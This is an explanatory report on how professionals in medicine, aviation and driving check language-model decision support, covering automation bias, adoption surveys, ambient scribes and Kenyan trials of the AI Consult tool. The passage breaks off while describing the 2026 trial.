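# Training and oversight for professionals who use language models as decision support

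## What does a professional have to do when a language model gives advice?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that has learned statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and produces new text in answer to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Doctors, pilots, air traffic staff, drivers, lawyers and police officers increasingly consult them in ordinary decisions, mostly as decision support, meaning that the software supplies advice, a draft or a warning and the professional makes the decision. The professional therefore also has to tell good output from bad, often in less time than doing the work from scratch would take.

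Decision support is much older than LLMs. *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) traces medical decision support to the 1950s and to the "expert systems" of the 1970s, such as MYCIN, which used rules to imitate a specialist's diagnostic reasoning. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cites a broad list of decision support tools that includes alerts, reminders, order sets, documentation templates and diagnostic support. Much of this software uses if-then rules, like those described in *The Infectious Diseases Orchestrator*, to flag a drug interaction or trigger an allergy check. A stall warning in a cockpit is a similar kind of decision support.

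### Why prose is harder to check than an alarm

Suppose software raises an allergy alert because a patient's record lists a penicillin allergy and the new order is for amoxicillin. The pharmacist only has to open the allergy list and check whether the entry is genuine. The same record and order will produce the same alert tomorrow, so the hospital can learn the alert's typical errors and teach new staff about them.

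LLM advice lacks most of these conveniences. Its content depends on how the user words the request, and the same request can produce different answers; Rahdari and colleagues list both among the known limits of LLMs in patient care. Two doctors asking about one patient may therefore get different advice, and neither can look up what the system normally advises. Output rests on statistical association, as *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* explains, and it can look authoritative while being incomplete or wrong. A single answer may also contain many claims of uneven quality. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, lists invented references and overconfident wrong reasoning among the failures that matter for safety.

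The effort needed to check a tool's advice may depend on the form the advice takes. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, compares software that marks a suspicious spot on an image with software that proposes a diagnosis in words. A clinician can check the spot quickly by looking at it, but checking the diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, which is the work the tool was meant to shorten. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly, and he says the same of the worry that fluent wording makes people more credulous. The first hypothesis is plausible because a written diagnosis has no marked spot to look at.

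How clinicians read such answers adds to the difficulty. Rahdari and colleagues watched 12 clinicians work through vignettes, which are written cases that stand in for real patients. (An experiment built on such cases is called a vignette trial.) In open chat, the clinicians typically scanned the answer, took one cue that confirmed their view, and moved on. A think-aloud study of 12 people cannot show how common this habit is. But the habit falls well short of independent verification, which means checking an output against a source or method that does not depend on the system that produced it, so asking the same model whether it is sure does not count.

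One weakness of alarms is that nobody can inspect an alert that never fired. Sánchez describes an outside evaluation of a widely deployed sepsis alert system across 38,455 hospital stays. The system missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not see the pattern.

### Advising, drafting and acting

What the professional has to check depends on the role the model plays.

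When the model **advises**, the professional compares its suggestion with their own view, if they have formed one. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany typically described working out their own diagnoses first and then using an LLM as a second opinion. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." These are self-reports, and trainees may be less careful in practice when they are busy.

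When the model **drafts** a visit note, a letter or a police report, the professional becomes an editor, who has to compare the draft with what happened and look for omissions. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift from decision-maker to reviewer, who accepts, rejects or revises. AHRQ also points out that people remember information better when they produce it themselves, so a doctor who did not write the note may remember less of the visit to check it against. *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?* warns that early inaccuracies can spread into later notes and recommendations.

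When the model **acts under supervision**, it carries out steps such as placing an order or changing a booking, while the professional watches and intervenes. Pilots with an autopilot and drivers of partly automated cars have done this kind of work for years. Timing is difficult, because an objection may be worthless once the model has acted. A draft order that goes out unless someone cancels it also counts as acting under supervision, even if the vendor calls it something else.

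All of these roles depend on human oversight, which means that a person has the knowledge, time and authority to check, correct or stop the system. Training can supply the knowledge, but the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or airline, has to provide the time and authority. EU law calls this organisation the deployer.

### Four outcomes

Each piece of advice is right or wrong, and the professional accepts or rejects it. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) bases its analysis on the four possible combinations.

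| | Professional accepts | Professional rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring advice that was right. Automation bias is a little narrower than over-reliance. It means accepting wrong advice when the professional's own judgement or the evidence would have led to a different conclusion. If a doctor would have made the same mistake alone, it isn't automation bias, because the machine did not cause it. Calibrated reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

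Researchers need to know what the person thought before seeing the advice to separate automation bias from shared error. The scheme in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records a first answer, shows the advice, and records the final answer. It sets aside cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, because agreement does not show whether one relied on the other. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show the advice immediately. They argue that much real work has no separate first answer, and that committing to one may anchor the person to it.

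None of this measures trust, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) treats as an attitude, whereas it treats reliance as behaviour. Someone may distrust a system and still have to use it. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used novices, so little of this research concerns experts.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) identifies another problem with the table, which grades a decision by whether the advice turned out to be right. The professional could not know that at the time. The alternative is to grade the strategy, so that deferring is appropriate when the system's expected performance is better than the person's. If a doctor follows a tool that is right in 95 of 100 similar cases and it is wrong this time, the table classes the decision as over-reliance even though it was defensible. The strategy seems the fairer standard for judging the doctor, but the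 outcome still matters for counting harm to patients.

An experiment with used cars shows why all four cells need counting. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 lay participants whether asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 gave them advice, on listings chosen so that it was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants who saw only the overall verdict made the correct decision in 61.8% of trials. Those who also saw separate verdicts on the photographs and specifications, with explanations, reached 66.9%, but mostly because they were more willing to agree with the model. They accepted right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%), although the second difference could be chance. Both groups averaged less than the 75% they would have reached by accepting every verdict. The study excluded car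 dealers and appraisers, so it is weak evidence about experts.

### When does checking help?

A short formula gives the accuracy of professional and model together:

**accuracy = p[1 − f(1 − h)] + (1 − p)c**

Here p is the model's accuracy, f the share of right advice that the professional rejects, h the chance that the professional still reaches a right answer after rejecting right advice, and c the share of wrong advice that the professional corrects. The first term covers cases where the advice was right and the professional's final answer is also right. The second covers cases where the advice was wrong and the professional corrected it. With only two possible answers, as with the cars, rejecting right advice always produces an error, so h is zero and the formula reduces to the sum of correct acceptances and correct overrides that Schoeffer and colleagues use. In diagnosis, a doctor can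 reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one, which is why c counts only errors that are corrected.

Take f = 0.1, h = 0.5 and c = 0.4. These inputs are illustrative and come from no study. Per 1,000 cases:

| | Model 85% accurate | Model 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 850 | 950 |
| Right advice rejected | 85 | 95 |
| Correct decisions lost | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| Wrong advice | 150 | 50 |
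| Errors put right | 60 | 20 |
| Net effect of checking | +17.5 | −27.5 |
| **Accuracy together** | **86.75%** | **92.25%** |

The same checking that raises accuracy from 85% to 86.75% with a weaker model lowers it from 95% to 92.25% with a stronger one, because the stronger model leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake. With these inputs, checking starts to lower accuracy once the model is more than about 89% accurate. To break even at 95%, the professional would have to correct 95% of the wrong advice or reject only about 4% of the right advice. The professional and the stronger model together are still more accurate than the professional and the weaker model, but less accurate than the stronger model alone.

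In practice, the inputs would not stay fixed. AHRQ notes that people watch a highly reliable system less closely, so c may fall as p rises. They may also reject less of its advice, which would lower f. If f fell to 0.02 and c to 0.2, accuracy with the 95% model would be 95.05%, so checking would barely change it.

The sum also treats all errors as equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues against this for community health workers known as ASHAs, because a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on usual care, while one who accepts a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. In the 95% column, checking would be worthwhile if the errors it caught were on average about 2.4 times as harmful as those it introduced. In other settings, rejecting correct advice can be the more harmful error, as when a pilot dismisses a correct terrain warning and has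 no safe default to fall back on.

Accuracy figures also don't determine who should be accountable for the result. Sánchez observes that a clinician may face liability for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one.

Finally, the formula doesn't show whether errors are correlated. If the professional tends to get the same cases wrong as the model, c will be far lower than the professional's usual accuracy suggests. A second model may not help. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied teams answering questions with AI help, wrong advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. When two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, the figure rose above 10%.

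### What training could change

Four kinds of training bear on different parts of the formula.

- **AI literacy training** is general teaching on what AI systems can do, how they fail and how to question them, not tied to one tool or task. The physicians in one trial that Sánchez reviews had completed 20 hours of it. It can make people more careful, but general caution may raise f along with c.
- **Tool-specific training** covers one system in one task, including its known limits and typical errors. A professional who knows where a tool is weak can concentrate the checking there, which should raise c at less cost in f.
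- **Failure-exposure training** has learners practise on cases with planted errors that they must catch. It aims squarely at c. The danger is that learners come to expect errors everywhere: with the 95% model above, a rise in f from 0.1 to 0.15 would cancel the benefit of raising c from 0.4 to almost 0.88.
- **Unaided practice** means doing the task regularly without the system. It guards against deskilling, the loss of a professional's unaided ability through reliance on a system. Both h and c depend on that ability, since a doctor who can no longer reach the diagnosis alone has little with which to correct a wrong one.

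## Where are language models used in routine work in medicine, aviation and driving?

Medicine uses language models in routine work much more widely than aviation or driving. US hospitals have bought language model products for whole departments, and hundreds of thousands of clinicians use one that they can sign up for individually. Aviation has mostly tried language models on documents, not on controlling aircraft. In driving, "AI" can mean a chat assistant in the dashboard or the software that steers the car, and much of what companies sell as "AI" doesn't use a language model.

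### How many physicians use AI at work

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February. It found that 72% had built at least one listed AI use into their own practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The list grew from 15 uses to 17 for the latest survey, which may explain a small part of the rise. The survey's summary puts current professional use at over 80%, which is a little too high because the underlying 81% includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered.

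The survey asked physicians about AI in general, so the last column below is an inference from the kind of task.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Likely technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% | LLM |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% | LLM |
| Billing codes, medical charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% | LLM, often with speech recognition; some older coding software |
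| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% | LLM |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% | LLM |
| Translation | 14% | 18% | LLM or dedicated translation software |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% | Mixed; may include software that reads images |

Most of the common uses involve drafting or summarising, and only about one in six physicians reported using AI to help with diagnosis. The figures don't show how often physicians use AI for each task, so a doctor who looks up one guideline a month counts the same as one who does so before every prescription.

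Training has not kept up. In the same survey, 27% of physicians had received no AI training from any source. Of the 73% who had received some, only 11% (about 8% of all respondents) described it as "a lot". The employer was the most common source, and 92% wanted more training. Physicians chose from a list of places where they might have learned about AI, such as medical school or an AI company, but were not asked what they had learned, so an hour's product demonstration and a course on how LLMs fail could both count as training.

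Other surveys give different levels of use. Doximity, a professional network for US clinicians, surveyed 3,151 of its physician members, and TechTarget's *Survey* reports that use rose from 47% in April 2025 to 63% in January 2026. The figures by specialty are hard to reconcile with that total, because neurologists had the highest rate, 64%, and the next specialties ranged from 61% down to 57%. The specialty figures may combine answers from the whole survey period, which began in November. *Clinical AI tool adoption is rapidly growing*, from the medical publisher and software company Wolters Kluwer, reports that 52% of doctors and 44% of nurses use generative AI every day.

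Doximity and Wolters Kluwer both have a commercial interest in AI, and physicians who like AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. It seems fair to estimate that roughly two-thirds of US physicians were using some form of AI at work in early 2026. The share using an LLM must be somewhat lower, but these surveys don't measure it separately.

### From the recorded visit to the signed note

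An ambient scribe records a consultation and drafts the clinical note from it. With older dictation software, the doctor spoke the note aloud, but an ambient scribe has to construct it from a conversation that wasn't meant as a note. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, describes the process as a chain in which each stage works only with the previous stage's output.

1. The clinician asks for the patient's consent and starts the recording. A phone, tablet or computer picks up the sound and converts it into numbers. Gestures and unspoken findings never enter the system.
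2. Speech recognition software turns the sound into a transcript by finding the most probable words. Further software works out who said what. This stage need not involve an LLM.
3. An LLM receives the transcript, along with instructions about the format of the note, and generates a draft one piece of text at a time.
4. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. From then on it is the clinician's note, and the clinician is responsible for what it contains.

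If a doctor asks a patient with chest pain, "Any pain down your left arm?" and she shakes her head, the microphone picks up the question but no answer. The transcript may attribute the question to the patient, or the LLM may treat it as a symptom, and the note then records arm pain that she denied. More likely, the note omits her answer. Kuhn cites a simulated evaluation of five scribes in which omissions made up roughly three-quarters of all errors. Omissions are also harder to spot than false statements, because the reviewer has to remember something that isn't on the page.

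Transcription quality also varies between patients. Kuhn cites research on home-health visits in which speech recognition performed worse for Black patients than for White patients. That research did not test complete scribes, but a poorer transcript gives the LLM less accurate information to work from. Interpreters, speech disorders and unfamiliar accents may also make transcripts less accurate, though researchers have not yet measured all of these effects for scribes.

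Whether the clinician can verify a doubtful line depends on what the product keeps. Some products store a recording, while others only process the sound as it arrives. The transcript helps the clinician find errors that the LLM introduced, but finding mistakes in the transcript itself requires the audio, the clinician's memory or the patient.

*The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a National Health Service pilot in two English counties, based on interviews with 45 people and 16 hours of observed consultations. Clinicians generally stopped typing during the visit and reviewed the scribe's output at the end. One scribe ran inside the electronic record. Another ran on a phone, and clinicians had to copy its text into the record by hand. Clinicians also had to say their reasoning aloud so that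 the scribe could record it. They need to be taught to voice their findings, a small skill they use before there is a draft to check.

In the United States, 62.6% of hospitals that use Epic's records software had adopted an ambient AI scribe by June 2025, according to a study described in TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools*. Epic hospitals made up 42.4% of the more than 6,500 hospitals in the sample, so those with a scribe were about 27% of the total. That figure excludes any hospitals outside the Epic group that also had one. Among non-profit Epic hospitals, 70.2% were likely to have a scribe, compared with 28.8% of for-profit hospitals.

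A hospital that has adopted AI scribes may still have many doctors without one. At five US academic health systems that introduced scribes between June 2023 and August 2025, 1,809 of the 8,581 clinicians in a study (21%) had access to one, according to TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience*. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI adoption isn't going as planned* reports that adoption at Stanford Health Care has reached 48%, while its executives had expected 30% by this stage. At Boston Children's Hospital, a little over half of outpatient clinicians use a scribe, and the chief medical information officer says it is rare for an emergency doctor not to use one.

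Some hospitals build their own AI scribes. Singapore General Hospital developed Note Buddy, which combines speech recognition with OpenAI's GPT-4o and supports English, Mandarin, Malay, Tamil and Cantonese. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* covers its use in outpatient clinics from December 2024 to May 2025, but the researchers observed consultations in only three of the five languages.

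Vendors are now extending scribes to draft orders for tests and prescriptions mentioned in conversation, as well as notes. The physician who leads the project at Stanford says the feature does not yet deliver consistent value there. It also moves the LLM from drafting towards acting under supervision, and an error in an order can reach the patient the same day.

### Evidence search and diagnostic advice

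OpenEvidence is the most widely used LLM search tool among US clinicians. A verified clinician types a question, and the system searches medical journals and guidelines and generates an answer with links to its sources. Clinicians can check the answer themselves by opening the links. An emergency physician quoted in Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*, which relays NBC News reporting, said she usually opens them.

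The best figures come from a study in the medical journal *JAMA*, which TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* summarises. The researchers examined 271 million queries from January 2024 to June 2026, a period in which monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the co-authors, although it did not fund the study. Usage logs do at least avoid the errors people make when recalling how often they use something.

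The study helps interpret the company's own claims. OpenEvidence has claimed that nearly 65% of US physicians used it across almost 27 million "clinical encounters" in April 2026. Active users in June averaged 39.5 queries each, or about 28 million in total. The two totals are so close that an "encounter" may simply be a query, and several queries may concern one patient or none. Mint also puts the number of US physicians on the platform at roughly 650,000, but the *JAMA* study found only 556,200 physicians among everyone who had submitted a query in two and a half years, though the researchers may have excluded some accounts. Even the lower number is large for a tool that almost nobody used at the start of 2024.

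Clinicians with under 10 years in practice asked 43.4 questions a month, compared with 29.9 for those with 20 years or more. Physicians also often asked about subjects outside their own specialty. About 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics, and 73% of anaesthesiologists' queries lay outside anaesthesiology. Looking up unfamiliar subjects is a sensible use of a reference tool, but many users are then asking about the subjects where they are least able to recognise a wrong answer, so they depend more on the linked source to check it.

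Diagnostic advice is harder to count because it doesn't always come from a product sold for diagnosis. Among physicians' OpenEvidence queries, 33.1% concerned treatment and management and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. A doctor who asks what could cause low potassium in a patient on a particular drug is both searching the literature and seeking diagnostic advice. In the American Medical Association's survey, that doctor might have ticked "summaries of research" and left "assistive diagnosis" blank. The survey's 17% for assistive diagnosis may therefore understate how many physicians let an LLM influence a diagnosis.

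Some systems run without the user asking a question. For instance, the Kenyan AI Consult system reviews what a clinician has entered in the record and warns the clinician if something looks wrong. This makes it more like an alarm than a tool for answering questions, even though an LLM produces the warning.

Availability also differs by country. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence, l'app usata dai due terzi dei medici* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom this year, citing the EU's AI Act. The Act is not UK law, so it can't fully explain the UK withdrawal. US adoption figures are a poor guide to which tools European doctors use.

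### Tools the employer has not approved

Many professionals use AI tools that their employer has not authorised. Wolters Kluwer (2026) commissioned a survey of 518 US health workers, half of them administrators, in December 2025. Forty per cent had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work, and one in ten said they had used one for direct patient care. In a separate account of the survey, Wolters Kluwer (2026) reports that 17% admitted using such a tool for any purpose.

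"Unauthorised AI" covers more than general chatbots like ChatGPT, and the survey doesn't show what share of it involves chatbots. Wolters Kluwer also sells hospitals the kind of approved software it recommends as the remedy. But the 17% figure could well be too low, because people may not admit in a survey to breaking their employer's rules.

Of the providers who had used an unapproved tool, 45% gave a faster workflow as their main reason, the most common answer, and 24% gave better functionality. These percentages come from a small group, about 44 providers if they reported such use at the same rate as other respondents.

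Before the English pilot began, many clinicians were already using scribes of their own choosing and pasting the output into patients' records, as Cresswell and colleagues describe, and this was part of the reason for the pilot. Vendors had encouraged the practice by offering clinicians free use before their organisation bought anything. At NYU Langone, a New York health system, clinicians were using OpenEvidence on their own before it was formally integrated, according to Avvenire. Organisations may later approve the tools that clinicians now use without approval, and those clinicians will already have formed habits.

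General chatbots are also easy to access. In the American Medical Association's survey, 77% of physicians used some AI system at least weekly outside work. 71% were concerned about patient privacy with AI from outside their institution, compared with 42% for AI their institution provided. Some employers allow a tool but restrict what staff may enter. MaineHealth, for example, advises its doctors not to enter protected patient information into OpenEvidence.

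Tool-specific training is limited because an employer can't teach staff the typical errors of a product it doesn't know they use. General AI literacy training at least applies to whatever AI tools they have on their phones.

### Aviation

No aviation authority is publicly known to have certified an LLM for a safety function in a cockpit or an air traffic control room. Autopilots, terrain warnings and collision-avoidance systems are a different kind of automation, with engineered logic and defined outputs. So is the software that warns a controller when two aircraft are on course to pass too close together. When people in aviation talk about AI assistants, they usually mean tools that help with text.

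The table lists the main uses. Its last column is a rough judgement based on public descriptions, and individual airlines may be further ahead than it shows.

| Task | What an LLM could do | Other automation for the task | Status of the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals and maintenance troubleshooting | Find the relevant passage and summarise it | Fault codes, software that predicts part failures | Early products and trials |
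| Notices to pilots | Expand abbreviations, sort by relevance to the flight | Filters by route, airport and time | Trials |
| Dispatch and traffic-flow planning | Explain a plan or summarise its constraints | Optimisation software that calculates the plan | Mostly proposed |
| Safety-report analysis | Group written reports by theme, draft summaries | Keyword search, older text classifiers | Research and analysts' trials |
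| Assistants for pilots and controllers | Answer questions, suggest procedures | Warnings, checklists, conflict alerts | Experimental |

Using an LLM to sort notices to pilots is tempting but risky. These notices, known as NOTAMs, report closed runways, broken lights and other hazards, in heavy abbreviation and often by the dozen. In 2017, an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco lined up with an occupied taxiway and came close to landing on it. The crew had received a notice that the parallel runway was closed, and US accident investigators blamed their ineffective review of it. An LLM that moved this notice to the top of the list would have helped, but if it had moved the notice to the bottom, the crew would have been even less likely to see it, and nothing in the sorted list would have shown them the error.

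Most systems in use in airline dispatch are not LLMs. Alaska Airlines, for example, has used a program called Flyways since 2021 to suggest routes to its dispatchers, who accept or reject each suggestion. Flyways uses machine learning to predict weather and traffic. Dispatchers can compare each suggested route directly with the filed one.

In Brazil, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a prototype assistant that uses an LLM to answer questions from manuals. It is for air force analysts who identify radars and other electronic equipment in reconnaissance images, and it runs without an internet connection because the material is secret. The software cuts the manuals into overlapping passages and indexes them by meaning. For each question, it retrieves the 20 closest passages, ranks them again with a slower and more precise model, and passes at most five to the LLM, which writes an answer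 with references to the manual. A maintenance assistant could use this method, called retrieval-augmented generation, in much the same way.

Retrieval gives the user something to check, but if the right passage isn't among the five retrieved, the LLM may produce a well-referenced answer from the wrong page. The Brazilian system also turns users' written complaints into standing instructions for later answers. In testing, the system began to produce numbered lists after one reviewer asked for them. The same mechanism could presumably preserve a mistaken correction, so someone would have to review the instructions as well as the answers.

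The prototype is still far from routine use. Four analysts took a ten-question test using the manual, and the developers gave the LLMs the same test separately. None of the analysts worked with the assistant, so the pilot study provides no evidence about how people would check its output. The analysts also do intelligence work on the ground rather than fly.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) includes a flight operations assistant among its applications, alongside medical and trading assistants. Its inclusion shows that the idea is recognised, but not how many dispatchers or pilots have such an assistant. Surveys have measured use among physicians, but there is no well-known equivalent count for aviation staff. Despite the lack of a certified cockpit system, a pilot in a hotel the night before a flight can still ask a general chatbot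 about a procedure.

### Driving

Some cars have a conversational assistant in the dashboard that runs on an LLM. Mercedes-Benz began a US trial of ChatGPT in its voice assistant in 2023, Volkswagen announced a similar feature for its cars in 2024, and Tesla added the chatbot Grok in 2025. Drivers can ask about a destination, a warning light or anything else. A lorry driver might ask whether a vehicle of a certain height can use a particular road, and a wrong answer would have consequences. It is unclear how many professional drivers rely on these assistants for work. More than 900,000 cars were eligible for the Mercedes-Benz trial, but that figure doesn't show how many people used the assistant.

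*Trustworthy Data- and ML-Ops for Intelligent Transportation Systems and Logistics* (Cinà, Scodeller and colleagues, 2026) reviews machine learning across transport, including traffic signals, deliveries and warehouses. Most of the applications it describes predict or optimise something and don't need a language model. It treats LLMs as an emerging addition that could explain the applications' results to operators in ordinary language.

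Driver coaching follows that pattern. Companies such as Samsara and Motive sell dashboard cameras that use image recognition to detect phone use or close following. An LLM can then summarise a week of these events for a manager or draft a message to the driver. If the camera mistakes a sandwich for a phone, the draft will still fluently describe phone use, and the manager will have to watch the clip to catch the error. Similarly, in dispatch, optimisation software assigns the loads, and dispatchers may use an LLM chat window to ask about them.

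Developers have also begun using language models to control cars. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, and sometimes a written instruction, and produces a path or commands for steering and speed. Developers usually start with a model already trained on large amounts of text and images, and hope that what it has learned about, say, a police officer's raised hand will help it handle situations that are rare in driving data. Adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, which millions of drivers already supervise, do not use language models.

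Whether this counts as an LLM depends partly on the definition. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term broadly enough to include large models that process images and commands. Under the narrower definition, an LLM is a system that produces text, so a model that outputs only a path does not qualify, even if it contains an LLM. The label matters little to the driver, who supervises the car and has no advice to read.

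In 2025 the Chinese carmaker Li Auto began to introduce to customers a driver-assistance system that it describes as a vision-language-action model. Other systems started as research. The British company Wayve tested LINGO-2, which drives and comments on its own driving, on public roads in 2024. That year Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described a research model called EMMA, built on Google's Gemini. A running commentary may not make supervision easier, because a comment can fit what the car did without reflecting the actual cause, and reading it takes the driver's eyes off the road.

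The last group is office staff who assist driverless vehicles remotely. They receive a request when a car meets something it can't resolve, such as a blocked lane. In the arrangement Waymo described in 2024, the car sends its camera views and a question, the human answers or suggests a path, and the car's own software keeps control of the driving. This exchange doesn't require an LLM, but a company could add one to summarise the scene for the worker, who would then have to judge within seconds whether the summary matched the pictures.

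## How much time and error do these systems save?

The measured savings are mostly small. In randomised trials, AI scribes have saved clinicians between almost nothing and about 20 minutes a day. In Kenya, an LLM that checks clinicians' decisions cut diagnostic and treatment errors by roughly a seventh, but a later trial did not show that patients did better. In aviation and driving, there is good evidence for older kinds of automation but almost none for language models.

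### How AI Consult reviews a visit

Both Kenyan studies took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training rather than a doctor's degree and often has no senior colleague to ask.

Penda's first LLM tool, introduced in 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's successor, AI Consult, which starts automatically.

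1. The officer types in the electronic record as usual. When the officer leaves a key field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's name.
2. The software also sends standing instructions. These summarise Kenyan guidelines and Penda's own practices, and give examples of minor and serious problems.
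3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer has to acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still leave the decision as it was. If the officer changes the entry, the model checks it again.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who had diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. AI Consult flagged that the diagnosis omitted the anaemia, and the officer added it. This kind of advice is easy to verify because the haemoglobin result is already in the record.

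A clinical officer interviewed for NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* said she thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but a yellow alert from the tool prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. The alert depended on someone having entered the heart rate, since the model has access only to the record.

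### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The tool ran silently for the other half, so researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received.

The study reports a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups (20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without) add up to 39,579. OpenAI's summary gives the first group as 20,859, so somebody probably swapped two digits. The error makes no practical difference to the results.

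A panel of 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They used a five-point scale and counted a 1 or 2 as an error. The table covers the main study period, which began on 1 March.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
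| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that AI Consult helped, but that about 49% of visits with it still contained a treatment error by the graders' standard, compared with about 57% of visits without it. For diagnosis, the error rates were about 29% with the tool and 35% without it.

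The physicians who graded the cases often disagreed. Agreement between pairs of graders was 0.23 for diagnostic errors and 0.22 for treatment errors, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement is more likely to hide a real difference than to create one, so it isn't the main worry.

More seriously, the graders saw only records. AI Consult encourages officers to write more, and by the end of the study their median note was 600 characters long, compared with 490 for colleagues without it. Graders may therefore have rated a well-documented visit above an equally good one with a thin note. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the graders and employed several of the authors.

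Patients reported little difference. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The gap could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not respond.

Clinicians with AI Consult also spent longer attending to each patient, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. If the tool prevents one treatment error every 13.9 visits, clinicians spend very roughly 48 extra minutes per treatment error avoided, although the tool also reduced the other kinds of error during those visits.

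### What active deployment involved

In the first month Penda trained the officers but did little to press them to use the tool. They left red alerts unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda's reviewers thought that most of the alerts were sound, so in March it began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment:

- Managers and a respected colleague at each clinic explained the tool's strengths and limits and coached officers individually. Teaching sessions used real visits in which an officer had acted on a red alert.
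- Coaches taught officers to complete the record during the visit. Some had been entering prescriptions after the patient had already gone to collect the medicine, when an alert was of little use.
- Penda calculated how often each officer left a red alert unresolved and showed officers how they ranked against their peers. Many were surprised.
- Penda publicly recognised the officers and clinics that used the tool well.

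The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Korom and colleagues conclude that the results depended on active deployment.

This is plausible, but during the first month Penda was also fixing the software by making its responses faster and removing alerts that did not suit Penda's clinics. No group received the fixed software without the coaching, so the study can't separate their effects.

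The coaching was also one-sided, because officers improved their ranking by resolving red alerts whether or not the alerts were right. By the end, the most responsive tenth of officers left almost none unresolved, which is ideal only if red alerts are almost never wrong. The programme aimed to lower the share of right advice that professionals reject (f in the accuracy formula), but it did not test whether officers could recognise wrong advice.

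### The 2026 trial: no clear effect on patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested the same tool in a cluster-randomised trial. Clinicians were randomised, and each patient belonged to the group of the clinician who saw them. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025.

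This trial measured what happened to real patients, whereas the vignette trials measured diagnostic accuracy. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned patients without knowing which group each patient was in, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events.

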